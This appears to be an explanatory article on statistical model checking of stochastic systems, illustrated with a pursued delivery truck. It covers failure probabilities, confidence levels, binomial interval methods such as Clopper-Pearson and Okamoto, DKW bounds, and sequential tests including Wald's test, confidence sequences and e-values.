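# Verifying the Safety of Stochastic Systems with Statistical Confidence, and What It Offers Machine Self-Confidence

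## What does it mean to verify that a random system is safe?

In computer science and engineering, verifying a system means showing that it meets a precisely stated requirement. For an ordinary program, the requirement can be absolute, such as that no input ever makes it divide by zero. A stochastic system can rarely meet an absolute requirement because its next state is partly random. Two runs from the same starting point can end differently, and a good design may still fail occasionally. Engineers therefore try to show that the probability of failure is at most some stated limit.

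The randomness can come from noisy sensors, hardware that degrades, or protocols that make random choices on purpose, as *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) notes. *The SCAN Statistical Model Checker* (Ghiorzi and Tacchella, 2026) models a robot together with its software and surroundings, and counts a model as stochastic if any of its parameters is a random variable. Technical standards for safety-critical equipment already define "safety integrity levels", which set acceptable probabilities or rates of failure. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes analyses of this kind for airbags, pacemakers and spacecraft.

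A run is one complete execution of the system, simulated or real. A safety property is a requirement that a specified bad event does not happen, usually within a stated time. The failure probability, p, is the probability that a run violates this property. Some papers use the complement instead. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) defines the safety probability as the probability that the system stays inside a prescribed safe region over a specified period, which is 1 − p when the bad event is leaving that region. The period can be infinite, which makes safety considerably harder to establish.

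### A truck and a pursuer

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) studies machine self-confidence, meaning a machine's own report of how well it expects to perform a task. The paper describes a self-driving truck that delivers doughnuts across a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to catch it. At each step the truck can go straight, turn left or right, go back or stay put, and ground sensors give some indication of where the gang is. Before departure, a human dispatcher who knows little about the truck's software decides whether the delivery goes ahead.

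Adapted to verification, a run is one delivery attempt, capture is the failure, and the operator wants a capture probability of at most 2%. That limit and all the other numbers attached to the truck here are illustrative. (The rewards and penalties in the original are too; Israelsen and colleagues call them arbitrary.)

The usual model for such a problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP. In each state an agent chooses an action. The next state is then random, with transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, illustrate this with a robot on a grid of six squares. On one square the robot can choose to go east or southeast. If it chooses east, it moves east with probability 0.6 and stays where it is with probability 0.4.

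A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. Once the policy is fixed, the agent has no choices left to make, so the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a model in which the next state is random and its probabilities depend only on the present state. This works only if the state contains everything that affects what happens next. The truck's state must therefore include its own position, the pursuer's position and, if the delivery has a deadline, the time elapsed.

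For simplicity, the example assumes that the truck can see where the pursuer is, which in practice would take very good sensors, and that the pursuer moves at random according to known probabilities. A pursuer who studied the truck's habits and adapted to them would require a different model, and the 2% would no longer refer to the same thing.

In a simple case, we can calculate p directly. Suppose the truck is one road segment from its destination and the pursuer is close by. In each step, the truck arrives with probability 0.90, the pursuer catches it with probability 0.02, and traffic holds it in place with probability 0.08. A truck held in traffic faces the same probabilities in the next step, so p = 0.02 + 0.08p, which gives p = 0.02/0.92, or about 2.17%. This is over the operator's limit, even though the risk per step is exactly 2%.

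### Failure probability and confidence

In practice, nobody knows p, so the operator has to infer it from runs. Suppose the operator simulates the stripped-down truck 100 times and sees no captures. If the true p is 2.17%, this happens about 11% of the time, so an operator who approves trucks after 100 clean runs will sometimes approve one that breaks the limit. The probability that a procedure makes this mistake is separate from p, and readers often confuse the two.

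The failure probability p is a property of the system, which includes the truck, its policy and its surroundings. Its value is fixed, so running more simulations does not change it. The confidence level 1 − δ describes the procedure that produced the claim, including the number of runs and the rule for drawing a conclusion from them. If many teams repeated the procedure, each with its own fresh runs, at least a fraction 1 − δ of them would reach a correct conclusion.

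Computer scientists call such a result "probably approximately correct", or PAC. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, define both parts of the term for estimates. "Approximately correct" means that the procedure returns an interval no wider than 2ε, so the midpoint is within ε of the true value if the interval contains that value. "Probably" means that the interval contains the true value with at least the stated probability. They call a procedure sound only if this holds for every possible true value. A procedure that reaches the stated probability on average but falls short for some values is not sound.

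A safety claim needs only an upper bound on the probability of failure, and ε becomes that bound. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the claim about the truck is that, with 95% confidence, it fails in at most 2% of runs.

"At most 2% of runs" refers to the long-run rate and does not limit the number of captures in any particular batch. Even if p is exactly 2%, a batch of 100 deliveries will include three or more captures about 32% of the time.

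The 95% is also not the probability that this truck meets the limit. The truck's p is fixed, and random sampling does not make it a matter of chance whether p is at most 2%. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to misinterpretations, likewise explains that the 95% in a confidence interval refers only to how often intervals computed from very many studies would contain the true value, and only if all the assumptions behind them were correct. Calculating a probability for p itself also requires a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of p was before the data came in.

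People with statistical training get this wrong too. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to statisticians and methodology instructors. It found misunderstandings in every group. A common one was treating a confidence interval as a range that contains the true value with the stated probability.

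For a safety case the error can be expensive. Imagine a manufacturer whose trucks all have a capture probability of 3%. A sound procedure, applied to each truck separately, would wrongly pass 5% of them at most in the long run. But every truck that passed would be over the limit, so among the trucks with a certificate the share of correct claims would be zero. This does not contradict the guarantee, as the formal statement makes clear. Reduced to its core, the condition in Wu and colleagues is

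P(the procedure accepts ⇒ failure probability ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the outer probability ranges over the random samples. An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so each rejection counts as a correct result. The guarantee limits how often a bad system gets through. What share of the approved systems are good depends also on how many bad ones went in.

### Where the evidence comes from

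There are broadly three ways to support a limit on p: compute it from a complete model, sample runs, or find a mathematical certificate.

This computation, called probabilistic model checking, extends the equation for the stuck truck to every state of the model. The capture probability is 1 in a state where the pursuer has caught the truck and 0 at the destination. In every other state, it is the average of the capture probabilities of the possible next states, weighted by the transition probabilities. A computer solves these equations together. For an MDP, it can also search over policies to find the lowest or highest failure probability that any policy could produce.

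Volk and colleagues demonstrate the method on a children's board game in which the players roll a die and try to pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. A reduced version of the game has 90 states and the full one has 22,469. With the best policy, the players win the full game with probability 0.6314. This figure has no confidence level because it was calculated without sampling. Numerical error can still matter, though. When Volk and colleagues loosened the solver's precision setting from 0.000001 to 0.1, the result was 0.5815.

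Each equation is easy to solve, but there can be too many of them. Suppose the truck's map has 100 positions. One truck and one pursuer then have 100 × 100 = 10,000 joint states. A second pursuer raises the count to a million. Ten roadside sensors, each either working or broken, multiply it by 1,024, to more than a billion. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables and of components that run in parallel, which is called the state space explosion. It also affects the truck's own planning. Israelsen and colleagues note that the standard exact method for finding an optimal policy has to search all combinations of states and actions, so mobile robots commonly use approximate solvers.

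Exhaustive exploration can run out of memory even on a small system. *Probabilistic Verification for Modular Network-on-Chip Systems* (Waddoups, Boe and colleagues, 2025) models grids of routers that pass data around a computer chip, where sudden changes in traffic disturb the power supply. For a grid of four routers, exhaustive exploration produced 3,446,073 states and used about 9.8 gigabytes of memory. For nine routers, it ran out of memory on a machine with 132 gigabytes. The team therefore used sampling for every grid larger than four routers. Sampling handled 64 routers with about 550 megabytes and took 5 to 21 minutes, depending on the kind of noise. Exhaustive exploration was used to check whether the routers behave correctly, and sampling to estimate how likely the power noise is, so their running times are not comparable.

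Exact computation is sometimes possible even for systems with many states. Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol with models of more than 10 billion states. This worked because the models were regular enough to be represented in compressed form. A road network with several moving vehicles and unreliable sensors may be much less regular.

Sampling, or statistical model checking, avoids the problem because it never builds the full set of states. It needs a simulator or a supply of real runs, and a way to tell whether a run violated the property. The share of failed runs then estimates p. The number of runs needed follows from ε and δ and doesn't depend on the number of states. Budde and colleagues point out that memory use also stays constant regardless of model size. Agha and Palmskog (2018), in *A survey of statistical model checking*, give a typical property: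 within some time bound, the probability that a queue holds more than five messages must be less than 0.01. They regard exact analysis of complex stochastic systems as generally infeasible, and sampling as more widely applicable and scalable.

A sampled result can be wrong, so it needs a confidence level. A simulation also gives direct evidence only about the period it covers, so a one-hour run gives none about the second hour. Someone also has to specify the truck's policy first, because a simulator cannot produce a run while the truck's choices are still open.

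A certificate is a function that assigns a number to every state and satisfies a few inequalities which together imply a limit on p. The stuck truck is simple enough to show the idea. Give capture the score 1, arrival the score 0 and the stuck state the score 0.022. After one step from the stuck state, the average score is 0.02 × 1 + 0.90 × 0 + 0.08 × 0.022 = 0.02176, which is no higher than 0.022. A score that is never negative and never rises on average can reach 1 only with a probability no greater than its starting value. So the capture probability is at most 2.2%, over any length of time, and the proof involved neither a simulation nor an equation to solve. (It does not help this operator. The inequality fails for any score below 2.17%, as it should, since that is the true value.)

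Certificates are most appealing when the state is continuous, such as a position and a speed, because the states cannot be checked one by one. The inequalities can instead hold over whole regions at once. Finding a suitable function is hard, and failing to find one does not prove the system unsafe, because the search may have missed a valid certificate.

Certificates for stochastic systems have traditionally required full knowledge of the random disturbances, because the average score after the next step can't be calculated without it. When engineers only have measurements of the disturbances, they can combine the approaches. Wu and colleagues assume known equations of motion but an unknown probability distribution for the disturbances, and search for a certificate using a finite set of disturbance samples. Their limit on the failure probability covers an infinite period, which no simulation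 could cover. Because the limit rests partly on samples, it again comes with a confidence level.

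## How many simulated runs does a safety claim need?

Statistical model checking goes back to two papers. *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* (Younes and Simmons, 2002) turned verification into a statistical test. Its procedure simulates runs until it can decide whether the probability of some behaviour is above or below a chosen threshold. The user sets limits beforehand on the probability of rejecting a true property and of accepting a false one.

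*Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking* (Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues, 2004) uses a number of runs fixed at the start to estimate the probability that a system meets a requirement, instead of giving only a yes-or-no answer after a number of runs that nobody can predict exactly. The paper tests this method on the dining philosophers, a standard problem in which philosophers around a table share forks and each needs two to eat. For three philosophers, sampling took 35 seconds, while PRISM, a program that computes such probabilities from the full model, took 0.4. For 25 philosophers, the model had about 10²⁴ states, and sampling took 531 seconds while PRISM took 2,470. PRISM ran out of memory at 30 philosophers, but sampling handled 100 in 2 hours and 19 minutes.

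Hérault and colleagues accepted an error (ε) of up to 0.01 in the estimate, and a probability (δ) of one in ten billion that the error would be larger. Their formula, n = 4 ln(2/δ)/ε², then requires 948,760 runs. An inequality from 1959 gives the same guarantee with an eighth as many runs.

### The Okamoto bound

A run either violates the safety property or does not, like a biased coin that lands on "failure" with probability p. If the runs are independent and all have the same p, the number of failures in n runs follows the binomial distribution, however complicated the system is. The observed share of failures, p̂, estimates p.

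Okamoto (1959), in *Some inequalities relating to the partial sum of binomial probabilities*, limited how far off this estimate can be. The probability that p̂ exceeds p by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). The same limit applies to errors in the other direction, so the probability of an error of at least ε either way is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for n gives

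n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound gives 18,445 runs, which is ln(40), about 3.689, divided by 0.0002 and rounded up. Many papers call it the Hoeffding bound, after a more general inequality that includes it as a special case.

Under this formula, increasing confidence takes far fewer additional runs than increasing precision. Going from 95% confidence to the one-in-ten-billion chance of error used by Hérault and colleagues raises the number of runs from 18,445 to 118,595. Keeping 95% confidence but reducing ε to 0.001 raises it to more than 1.8 million.

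The formula does not contain p, so the operator can plan the simulations without knowing anything about the truck. But the bound has to hold even when p is one half, where p̂ scatters most from batch to batch, so it requires more runs than necessary when p is far from one half. At p = 1%, the scatter is only a fifth as large. An error margin of one percentage point is also coarse for a truck with a 2% limit. If 1.2% of 18,445 simulated deliveries ended in capture, the Okamoto bound would not support the claim that p is at most 2%.

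### Runs without a failure

An operator who expects no captures at all can use a much shorter argument. Suppose that p is larger than the limit ε. The probability that n runs in a row are all clean is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which is smaller than (1 − ε)ⁿ. So if n is large enough that

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ,

a system over the limit has a probability below δ of producing n clean runs. The operator accepts the system if all n runs are clean and rejects it otherwise.

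Supporting a limit of "at most 1%" with 95% confidence takes 299 clean runs, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is 0.0495, just under 0.05. With 298 runs the figure is 0.05004, slightly too high. A limit of 0.1% takes 2,995 clean runs, and the truck's 2% takes 149. At 95% confidence, the number needed is roughly 3/ε, where ε is the limit. *Energy-preserving Bayesian model reduction* (2026) applies the same reasoning to randomly drawn mathematical models, each of which passes or fails a stability check, and gets about 3,000 samples for a 0.1% limit.

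With the failure-free test, a limit ten times stricter therefore requires ten times as many runs, compared with a hundred times as many under the Okamoto bound. Even the one-sided Okamoto bound, which uses ln(1/δ) instead of ln(2/δ), needs 14,979 clean runs to support the claim that the failure-free test supports with 299.

A single failure is enough to fail the test, and good systems sometimes fail. A truck with p = 0.5% is four times safer than the operator requires, yet it has a 53% chance of at least one capture in 149 deliveries. The operator can plan for this by allowing some captures and simulating more deliveries. By the same binomial calculation, the operator can claim "at most 2%" after 236 runs with no more than one capture, or 313 runs with no more than two.

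The operator has to choose among these plans before starting. Someone who sees one capture in 149 runs and then continues to 236 gives a bad truck two chances to pass. A truck with p just over 2% passes this combined procedure about 7.5% of the time, which is more than the intended 5%.

Engineers use the failure-free test today to check controllers trained by machine learning. In *SMC-ES*, Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026) search for a control policy, simulate it under random conditions, and accept it only if they find no violations. They add each violation to the search as a case that the next policy must handle. They set both ε and δ to 1%. They also ran the safety part of the test on 25 publicly available policies for simulated walking robots, and 19 failed.

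The 19 failures show that those policies are not flawless, but not that each one breaks the 1% limit. For ε = δ = 1%, the formula requires 459 clean runs, but Curcio and colleagues report that their policies had to pass well over 1,000. A policy that fell over in only 0.2% of runs would be well inside the 1% limit, but would still fail a 1,000-run test about 86% of the time.

Extra runs are sensible when a search tests several candidates in turn, because each bad one might pass by luck. If the designer allows for up to ten candidates and wants at most a 1% overall risk of accepting a bad one, limiting the risk to 0.1% per candidate is enough. This raises the requirement from 459 to 688 clean runs per candidate, so a tenfold reduction in risk takes only about 50% more runs.

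### The Clopper-Pearson interval

Suppose the operator simulates 1,000 complete deliveries and the truck is captured in 12 of them, or 1.2%. A truck whose true capture rate is above the 2% limit could still have produced this result by luck.

Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, gave the standard way to handle such a count. It amounts to trying out possible values of p and discarding those that make the data too surprising. To find the upper end of a 95% interval, raise p until 12 or fewer captures in 1,000 would occur only 2.5% of the time. This happens at p = 2.09%. To find the lower end, reduce p until 12 or *more* captures would occur only 2.5% of the time, which gives 0.62%. In general, for x failures in n runs, the interval is

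[B(δ/2; x, n − x + 1), B(1 − δ/2; x + 1, n − x)],

where B(q; a, b) is the q-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters a and b. Any statistics package can evaluate it. If x is zero, the lower end is simply 0.

The Okamoto bound is much less informative about the same 1,000 deliveries. Its error margin is 4.3 percentage points, so the interval runs from 0 to 5.5%.

The truck narrowly misses the 2% target under the Clopper-Pearson interval, which has an upper limit of 2.09%. But that interval uses half of its 5% error allowance for the lower limit, and the operator only needs to know how high the risk could be. A one-sided limit uses the whole 5% for the upper end. That limit is 1.94%, so the truck passes.

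If p were exactly 2%, about 3.8% of batches would have 12 or fewer captures. That is below the 5% allowed by the one-sided limit but above the 2.5% allowed on each side by the two-sided interval. Both calculations are correct, and the one-sided limit is the right one for a claim of the form "at most 2%". An operator who would have announced either a high or a low failure rate, depending on the data, needs the two-sided interval. Using a one-sided limit for whichever claim looks better could double the error rate to 10%.

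The failure-free test is a special case of the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound. With no failures in n runs, the upper limit on the failure probability is 1 − δ^(1/n), which is just under 1% for n = 299 and δ = 0.05.

The Clopper-Pearson interval also saves runs when estimating p to a given precision. For ε = 0.01 at 95% confidence, Budde and colleagues put its worst case at 9,701 runs, against 18,445 for the Okamoto bound, and far fewer are enough when p is close to 0 or 1. They recommend Clopper-Pearson for estimating probabilities and advise against the Okamoto bound altogether. Researchers have been slow to switch. In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) found that work on estimating the transition probabilities of an unknown MDP mostly relied on Hoeffding's inequality. They also proved that one newly proposed alternative was a weaker version of the Clopper-Pearson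 interval, which dates from 1934.

### Intervals that are wrong too often

Most introductory statistics courses teach a simpler interval, named after Abraham Wald. At 95% confidence it is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

The normal approximation relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent outcomes approximately follows a bell curve. It is good when the probability of failure, p, is near one half, but can be very poor for rare failures, which are the cases that matter in safety work.

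About 11% of 100-run batches from the stuck truck contain no captures. In those batches, p̂ and the square root are both 0, so the interval shrinks to the single point 0 and misses the true value. The "95%" interval therefore contains the true value at most 89% of the time. With p = 0.1% and 1,000 runs, 37% of batches have no failures, so the interval is right at most 63% of the time. These errors are dangerous because they make the system look perfectly safe.

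A method's coverage is the probability that its interval contains the true value, and it varies with both n and p. Budde and colleagues list the Wald, Wilson, Agresti-Coull, arcsine and logit intervals as methods whose coverage is too low for some values of p. All five rely on the central limit theorem in some way.

The table gives four two-sided 95% intervals for 1,000 simulated deliveries.

| Method | 12 captures | No captures |
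|---|---|---|
| Okamoto | 0 to 5.5% | 0 to 4.3% |
| Wald | 0.53% to 1.87% | 0 to 0 |
| Wilson | 0.69% to 2.09% | 0 to 0.38% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.62% to 2.09% | 0 to 0.37% |

The truck would meet the 2% limit under the Wald interval, even in its two-sided form. The Wilson interval is a much stronger alternative to Clopper-Pearson and gives nearly the same result here, but it can do worse when p is very small. If p is about 0.017%, a batch of 1,000 runs has a 16% chance of containing at least one failure. Any such batch produces a Wilson interval entirely above the true value, so coverage is about 84%. These errors overstate the danger, so an operator who only wants an upper limit could accept them.

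Other uses depend on both ends of the interval. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) estimates how often a machine's perception system reports each possible observation in each state, then combines all the intervals into one guarantee. That guarantee is valid only if every interval meets its own confidence level, so the paper uses Clopper-Pearson intervals even though they are wider.

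The main argument against exact methods is that their intervals are too wide. The number of failures is always a whole number, so Clopper-Pearson usually cannot achieve exactly 95% coverage and gives wider intervals than necessary. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) treats this as a trade-off, while noting that some regulators insist on exact intervals. When planning a simulation, using an exact method can add very few runs. For ε = 0.01, the Wald formula requires 9,604 runs in the worst case, only 97 fewer than Clopper-Pearson.

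Vasileva and Zuliani, in *An Evaluation of Estimation Techniques for Probabilistic Verification*, recommend a modified Wald interval for probabilities near 0 or 1 because it needs fewer samples. For p = 0.005, a confidence level of 99.99% and an interval size of 0.01, it needed 1,078 samples, while a Bayesian interval similar to Clopper-Pearson needed 4,440. When no failures occur, the estimated standard deviation would be zero, so the modified method replaces it with 1/n², where n is the number of samples.

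This doesn't fix the problem. After 100 clean runs, the modified 95% interval ends at about 0.002%, while the one-sided exact limit is 2.95%. The stuck truck, whose p is 2.17%, would have 100 clean runs, and so get the 0.002% limit, in 11% of batches. Vasileva and Zuliani themselves note that their interval tends to underestimate the true probability. It may be acceptable for a rough estimate when simulation takes a great deal of computation, but it should not support a safety claim.

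Software often makes this choice for the user. Budde and colleagues reviewed the default methods of eleven statistical model checkers, as of 2024. Eight of the tools let the user set the number of runs when estimating a probability, and five of those used a sound method by default. COSMOS and UPPAAL SMC used Clopper-Pearson, while C-SMC, Plasma Lab and the team's own tool, MODES, used the Okamoto bound. The other three, FIG, PRISM and SBIP, used unsound intervals.

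Tools that let the user set the precision and then choose the number of runs themselves did worse. Only two of the ten, Plasma Lab and SBIP, had a provably sound default, and both used the Okamoto bound. Most of the others kept sampling until the interval was narrow enough, a stopping rule that makes even Clopper-Pearson unsound. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) compare this rule to repeating an experiment until the result "looks right". MODES now calculates the worst-case number of runs for Clopper-Pearson before sampling starts.

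### Averages and whole distributions

Deliveries also vary in when they arrive and how much they cost. Verification researchers call any such quantity a reward, even when lower values are better, and call its average over all possible runs the expected reward. Clopper-Pearson doesn't apply to these quantities because it requires each outcome to be either a success or a failure.

Hoeffding's inequality does apply if the reward has a known minimum a and maximum b. The error margin is then the Okamoto margin multiplied by b − a. Suppose the simulator cuts off every delivery at 120 minutes, and 1,000 deliveries took between 30 and 60 minutes, averaging 45. The Okamoto margin for 1,000 runs is 4.3%, which is about 5.2 minutes out of 120. With 95% confidence, the true average lies between 39.8 and 50.2 minutes.

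This ignores the fact that no delivery came anywhere near 120 minutes. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, or DKW, makes use of it. Let F(x) be the probability that a delivery takes at most x minutes, and F̂(x) the share of simulated deliveries that did. The inequality states that

P(the largest gap between F̂ and F, over all x, exceeds ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

The right-hand side is the same as in the Okamoto bound, but the left-hand side covers every x at once. After 1,000 runs, we can be 95% confident that the observed curve is within 4.3 percentage points of the true curve at every x.

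The most extreme curves that still fit within this band give the limits on the average. Changing the fastest 4.3% of the simulated deliveries to the full 120 minutes gives the slowest curve. Those deliveries took at least 30 minutes, so the change adds at most 3.9 minutes to the average. Changing the slowest 4.3% to zero gives the fastest curve and subtracts at most 2.6 minutes. The true average therefore lies between 42.4 and 48.9 minutes, a range of 6.5 minutes, compared with more than 10 from Hoeffding's inequality.

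Budde and colleagues prove that the DKW interval always lies inside the Hoeffding interval and can be as little as half as wide. On 44 test cases built from a public set of verification models, with 500,000 runs each, the Hoeffding interval was typically 1.72 times as wide as the DKW interval. They therefore recommend DKW for expected rewards when the number of runs is fixed. DKW has no advantage for a plain safety property, because with only two possible outcomes it reduces to the Okamoto bound.

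They used the same 44 cases to test how often unsound intervals miss the reference value in practice. For each case they computed a 95% interval from 1,000 runs, repeated this 5,000 times, and measured coverage, the share of intervals that contained the reference value. Coverage for the ordinary interval based on the central limit theorem was below 95% in 31 cases, and in ten of them by more than chance could explain. Its lowest coverage was 90.8% and its average was 94.6%. When the procedure kept sampling until the interval was narrow enough, coverage fell as low as 72.3%. The DKW interval had at least 99.9% coverage in every case.

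For these models, the ordinary interval mostly contained the true value slightly less often than its stated confidence level, and the DKW interval was far wider than necessary. The extra width can still be useful because a bad case may not be visible in the data. Budde and colleagues also built a small model in which a very large reward turns up about once in 1,000 runs. A batch of 500 runs misses it about 61% of the time, and the data then look normal. In their tests, the nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 39% of the time.

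The same model shows why the known maximum is essential. If a reward has no upper limit, an outcome too rare to appear in the sample can still dominate the average, and no statistical method can rule this out from the samples alone. For Markov chains, one can in theory derive a limit from the model's size and its smallest transition probability. But Budde and colleagues found that for a chain of just five states, this limit allows for more than 100 million successive attempts to reach the goal, which makes it useless in practice. Even without a known maximum, DKW can provide a lower limit on the average if rewards are never negative. In their tests, using ten times as many runs reduced the gap between that lower limit and the true average by a factor of about 2.6.

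Some questions about the tail of a distribution are easier to answer than questions about its average. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) uses the DKW band to bound quantiles, such as the time within which 95% of deliveries arrive. After 1,000 runs, that time lies between the observed 90.7% and 99.3% quantiles, with 95% confidence. For a coupon-collecting model with 17 billion states, 100 runs gave a lower bound of 10.08 on the average number of draws but no upper bound, and placed the 30% quantile between 9 and 11. Both results come from a single band, so both hold at once at the stated confidence level, and the user does not have to divide δ between them.

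## Can testing stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough?

Apart from Younes and Simmons's procedure, the methods in the last section fix the number of runs in advance, which is wasteful when the answer is obvious early. If the pursuer catches the truck on three of its first ten deliveries, another 139 runs aren't needed to show that the truck's capture rate exceeds a 2% limit. A sequential test checks the results after every run and stops once they are decisive. The number of runs then depends partly on chance, but the ordinary guarantees assume that it was fixed in advance.

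### Two hypotheses with a gap between them

Younes and Simmons's procedure chooses between two hypotheses about p, that the system is safe enough and that it is not. It has separate limits on the probability of passing an unsafe system and the probability of failing a safe one.

Putting the border between the hypotheses at exactly 2% would make the test impractical. Distinguishing a truck with p = 1.999% from one with p = 2.001%, with both error rates at 5%, takes roughly half a billion runs. The user therefore leaves a gap between the hypotheses, called the indifference region, and accepts either verdict if p falls inside it. For the truck, "safe" could mean that p is at most 1% and "unsafe" that p is at least 3%.

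Younes and Simmons took their test from Abraham Wald, who published the sequential probability ratio test in 1945. It compares how probable the observed results would be if p were 1% with how probable they would be if p were 3%. After n runs with x captures, the ratio is

R = (0.01/0.03)ˣ × (0.99/0.97)ⁿ⁻ˣ.

R starts at 1. Each clean run multiplies it by 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02, and each capture divides it by three. With both error rates at 5%, Wald's rule is to declare the truck safe when R reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19, declare it unsafe when R falls to 1/19, and otherwise simulate another delivery.

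With no captures, R exceeds 19 after 145 runs. Each capture adds about 54 to the number of clean runs required, so a truck with one capture passes after 200 runs in all. Three captures within the first 20 runs are enough for an "unsafe" verdict.

On average, the test takes about 300 runs if p is 1% and about 230 if p is 3%. A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error limits needs about 520. Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke (2013) note in *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking with Application to Stateflow/Simulink Verification* that no test with the same error rates needs fewer runs on average at either value of p.

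Wald's thresholds are approximate, so one of the error rates could be as high as 5.3%. Raising the upper threshold to 20 keeps the probability of passing an unsafe truck at 5% or less and requires only two more clean runs, 147 instead of 145.

### When p lies inside the gap

The stuck truck from the first section has p = 2.17%, which is over the operator's limit but inside the indifference region. Wald's test returns a "safe" verdict for it more than a quarter of the time, and none of these verdicts counts as an error. Budde and colleagues accept the test as sound on the understanding that the indifference region serves as the error margin.

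So a "safe" verdict here supports only the claim that p is below 3%. An operator who needs p to be at most 2% must set the *unsafe* hypothesis at 2%. Testing 2% against 1% takes 291 clean runs, plus about 68 more for each capture. The failure-free test takes only 149 clean runs for the same limit, but the truck fails it at the first capture.

The test is also slowest inside the gap. When p is about 1.8%, captures and clean runs cancel out on average, so R moves up and down by chance until it crosses a threshold. This takes more than 400 runs on average, with no fixed maximum. With both error rates at 0.1%, the average at this value of p rises to about 2,200, while a fixed-size test needs fewer than 1,800. Zuliani and colleagues warn of this, as do Jha, Clarke and colleagues in *A Bayesian Approach to Model Checking Biological Systems* (2009). A simulation budget based on the typical case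 can therefore run out before the test reaches a decision on a system whose p is inside the gap.

### Why an ordinary interval cannot be checked after every run

An operator who skips Wald's test, recomputes the Clopper-Pearson limit after each run, and stops as soon as it drops below 2% can be wrong more than 5% of the time. Each limit, taken alone, is wrong at most 5% of the time, but the operator computes many of them and acts on the first favourable one.

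A truck with p just over 2% passed about 7.5% of the time when it had only two chances, at 149 and 236 runs. Checking after every run gives it a third chance at 313 runs with two captures, and further chances after that. By run 720, the probability that it has passed is about 15%, three times the stated error rate, and this probability keeps rising.

By the law of the iterated logarithm, the observed failure rate in an endless series of runs will repeatedly differ from p by more than the margin of an ordinary interval. Kueffner and colleagues prove that, for the usual kinds of interval at a high enough confidence level, there are values of p for which at least one interval in the series is wrong with probability one, so someone who keeps testing will eventually get a wrong interval.

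Budde and colleagues show that stopping when the interval is narrow enough is also unsound, even though the rule does not favour either verdict. They call this procedure "sequential Clopper-Pearson". The width of the interval depends on the observed failure rate, so the stopping time and the estimate are linked. For a 95% interval no more than two percentage points wide, a batch without captures can stop after 183 runs, whereas a batch with two captures needs about 350. If the early runs happen to include too few captures, testing can stop while the estimate is still too low. If they include too many, testing continues and later runs can correct the estimate. For a 90% confidence level and an error margin of five percentage points, Budde and colleagues calculated that the coverage fell below 90% for some values of p. Sequential Clopper-Pearson was the default method in UPPAAL SMC when the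 user set the precision.

### Planned looks and two-stage tests

An operator who wants to look more than once can divide the 5% among the looks. With two looks at 2.5% each, the truck passes after 183 clean runs, or after 277 with at most one capture. The total risk stays within 5% because the probability of at least one error is no more than the sum of the separate error probabilities (the union bound).

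The same idea works for an unlimited number of looks if the shares add up to no more than 5%. But Kueffner and colleagues show that if the operator looks every 100 runs and halves the share each time, the width of the intervals does not approach zero, however many runs there are, because the stricter confidence requirement at each look cancels the benefit of the extra runs. Reducing the shares more slowly and leaving longer and longer gaps between looks works much better.

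A two-stage procedure uses a first batch of runs to decide how large the second should be. Budde and colleagues describe a version that uses part of δ to compute a rough interval for p, then calculates how many runs the least favourable value in that interval would require. Suppose the operator wants an error margin of one percentage point and splits a δ of 5% into 1% for the first stage and 4% for the second. If 1,000 runs produce 12 captures, the rough interval ends at about 2.4%. A second batch of about 1,100 runs, analysed separately, is then enough. The total is about 2,100 runs, compared with the 9,701 that Clopper-Pearson needs when nothing is known about p.

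Another correction, which Budde and colleagues attribute to Frey, keeps the check after every run but raises each interval's confidence level enough to make the overall coverage correct. Finding the right confidence level is already very hard for somewhere between 100 and 1,000 runs.

### Confidence sequences and e-values

A 95% confidence sequence gives a new interval after every run, and with probability at least 95%, the intervals contain p for *every* n. An ordinary 95% interval is guaranteed to contain p with that probability only when the number of runs, n, is chosen in advance. With a confidence sequence, the operator can stop at any moment and for any reason, including that the result looks good, and the guarantee still holds.

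Many confidence sequences rest on an argument about betting. A gambler starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that p is at least 2%, at odds that let no strategy make money on average if the hypothesis is true. The gambler's capital is then an e-value, which Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, define as a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the hypothesis is true. By Ville's inequality, from 1939, if the hypothesis is true, the probability that the capital ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20, however long the betting goes on. So if it does reach $20, the operator can reject the hypothesis with 95% confidence.

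Different ways of betting give different tests. A gambler who stakes everything on each delivery multiplies the capital by 1/0.98 after every clean run and loses it all at the first capture. The capital passes $20 after 149 clean runs, so this test is the same as the failure-free test. A more cautious gambler might gain 1% on each clean run and lose 49% on each capture. This gambler needs 302 clean runs to pass $20 if there are no captures, but each capture adds only about 68 more.

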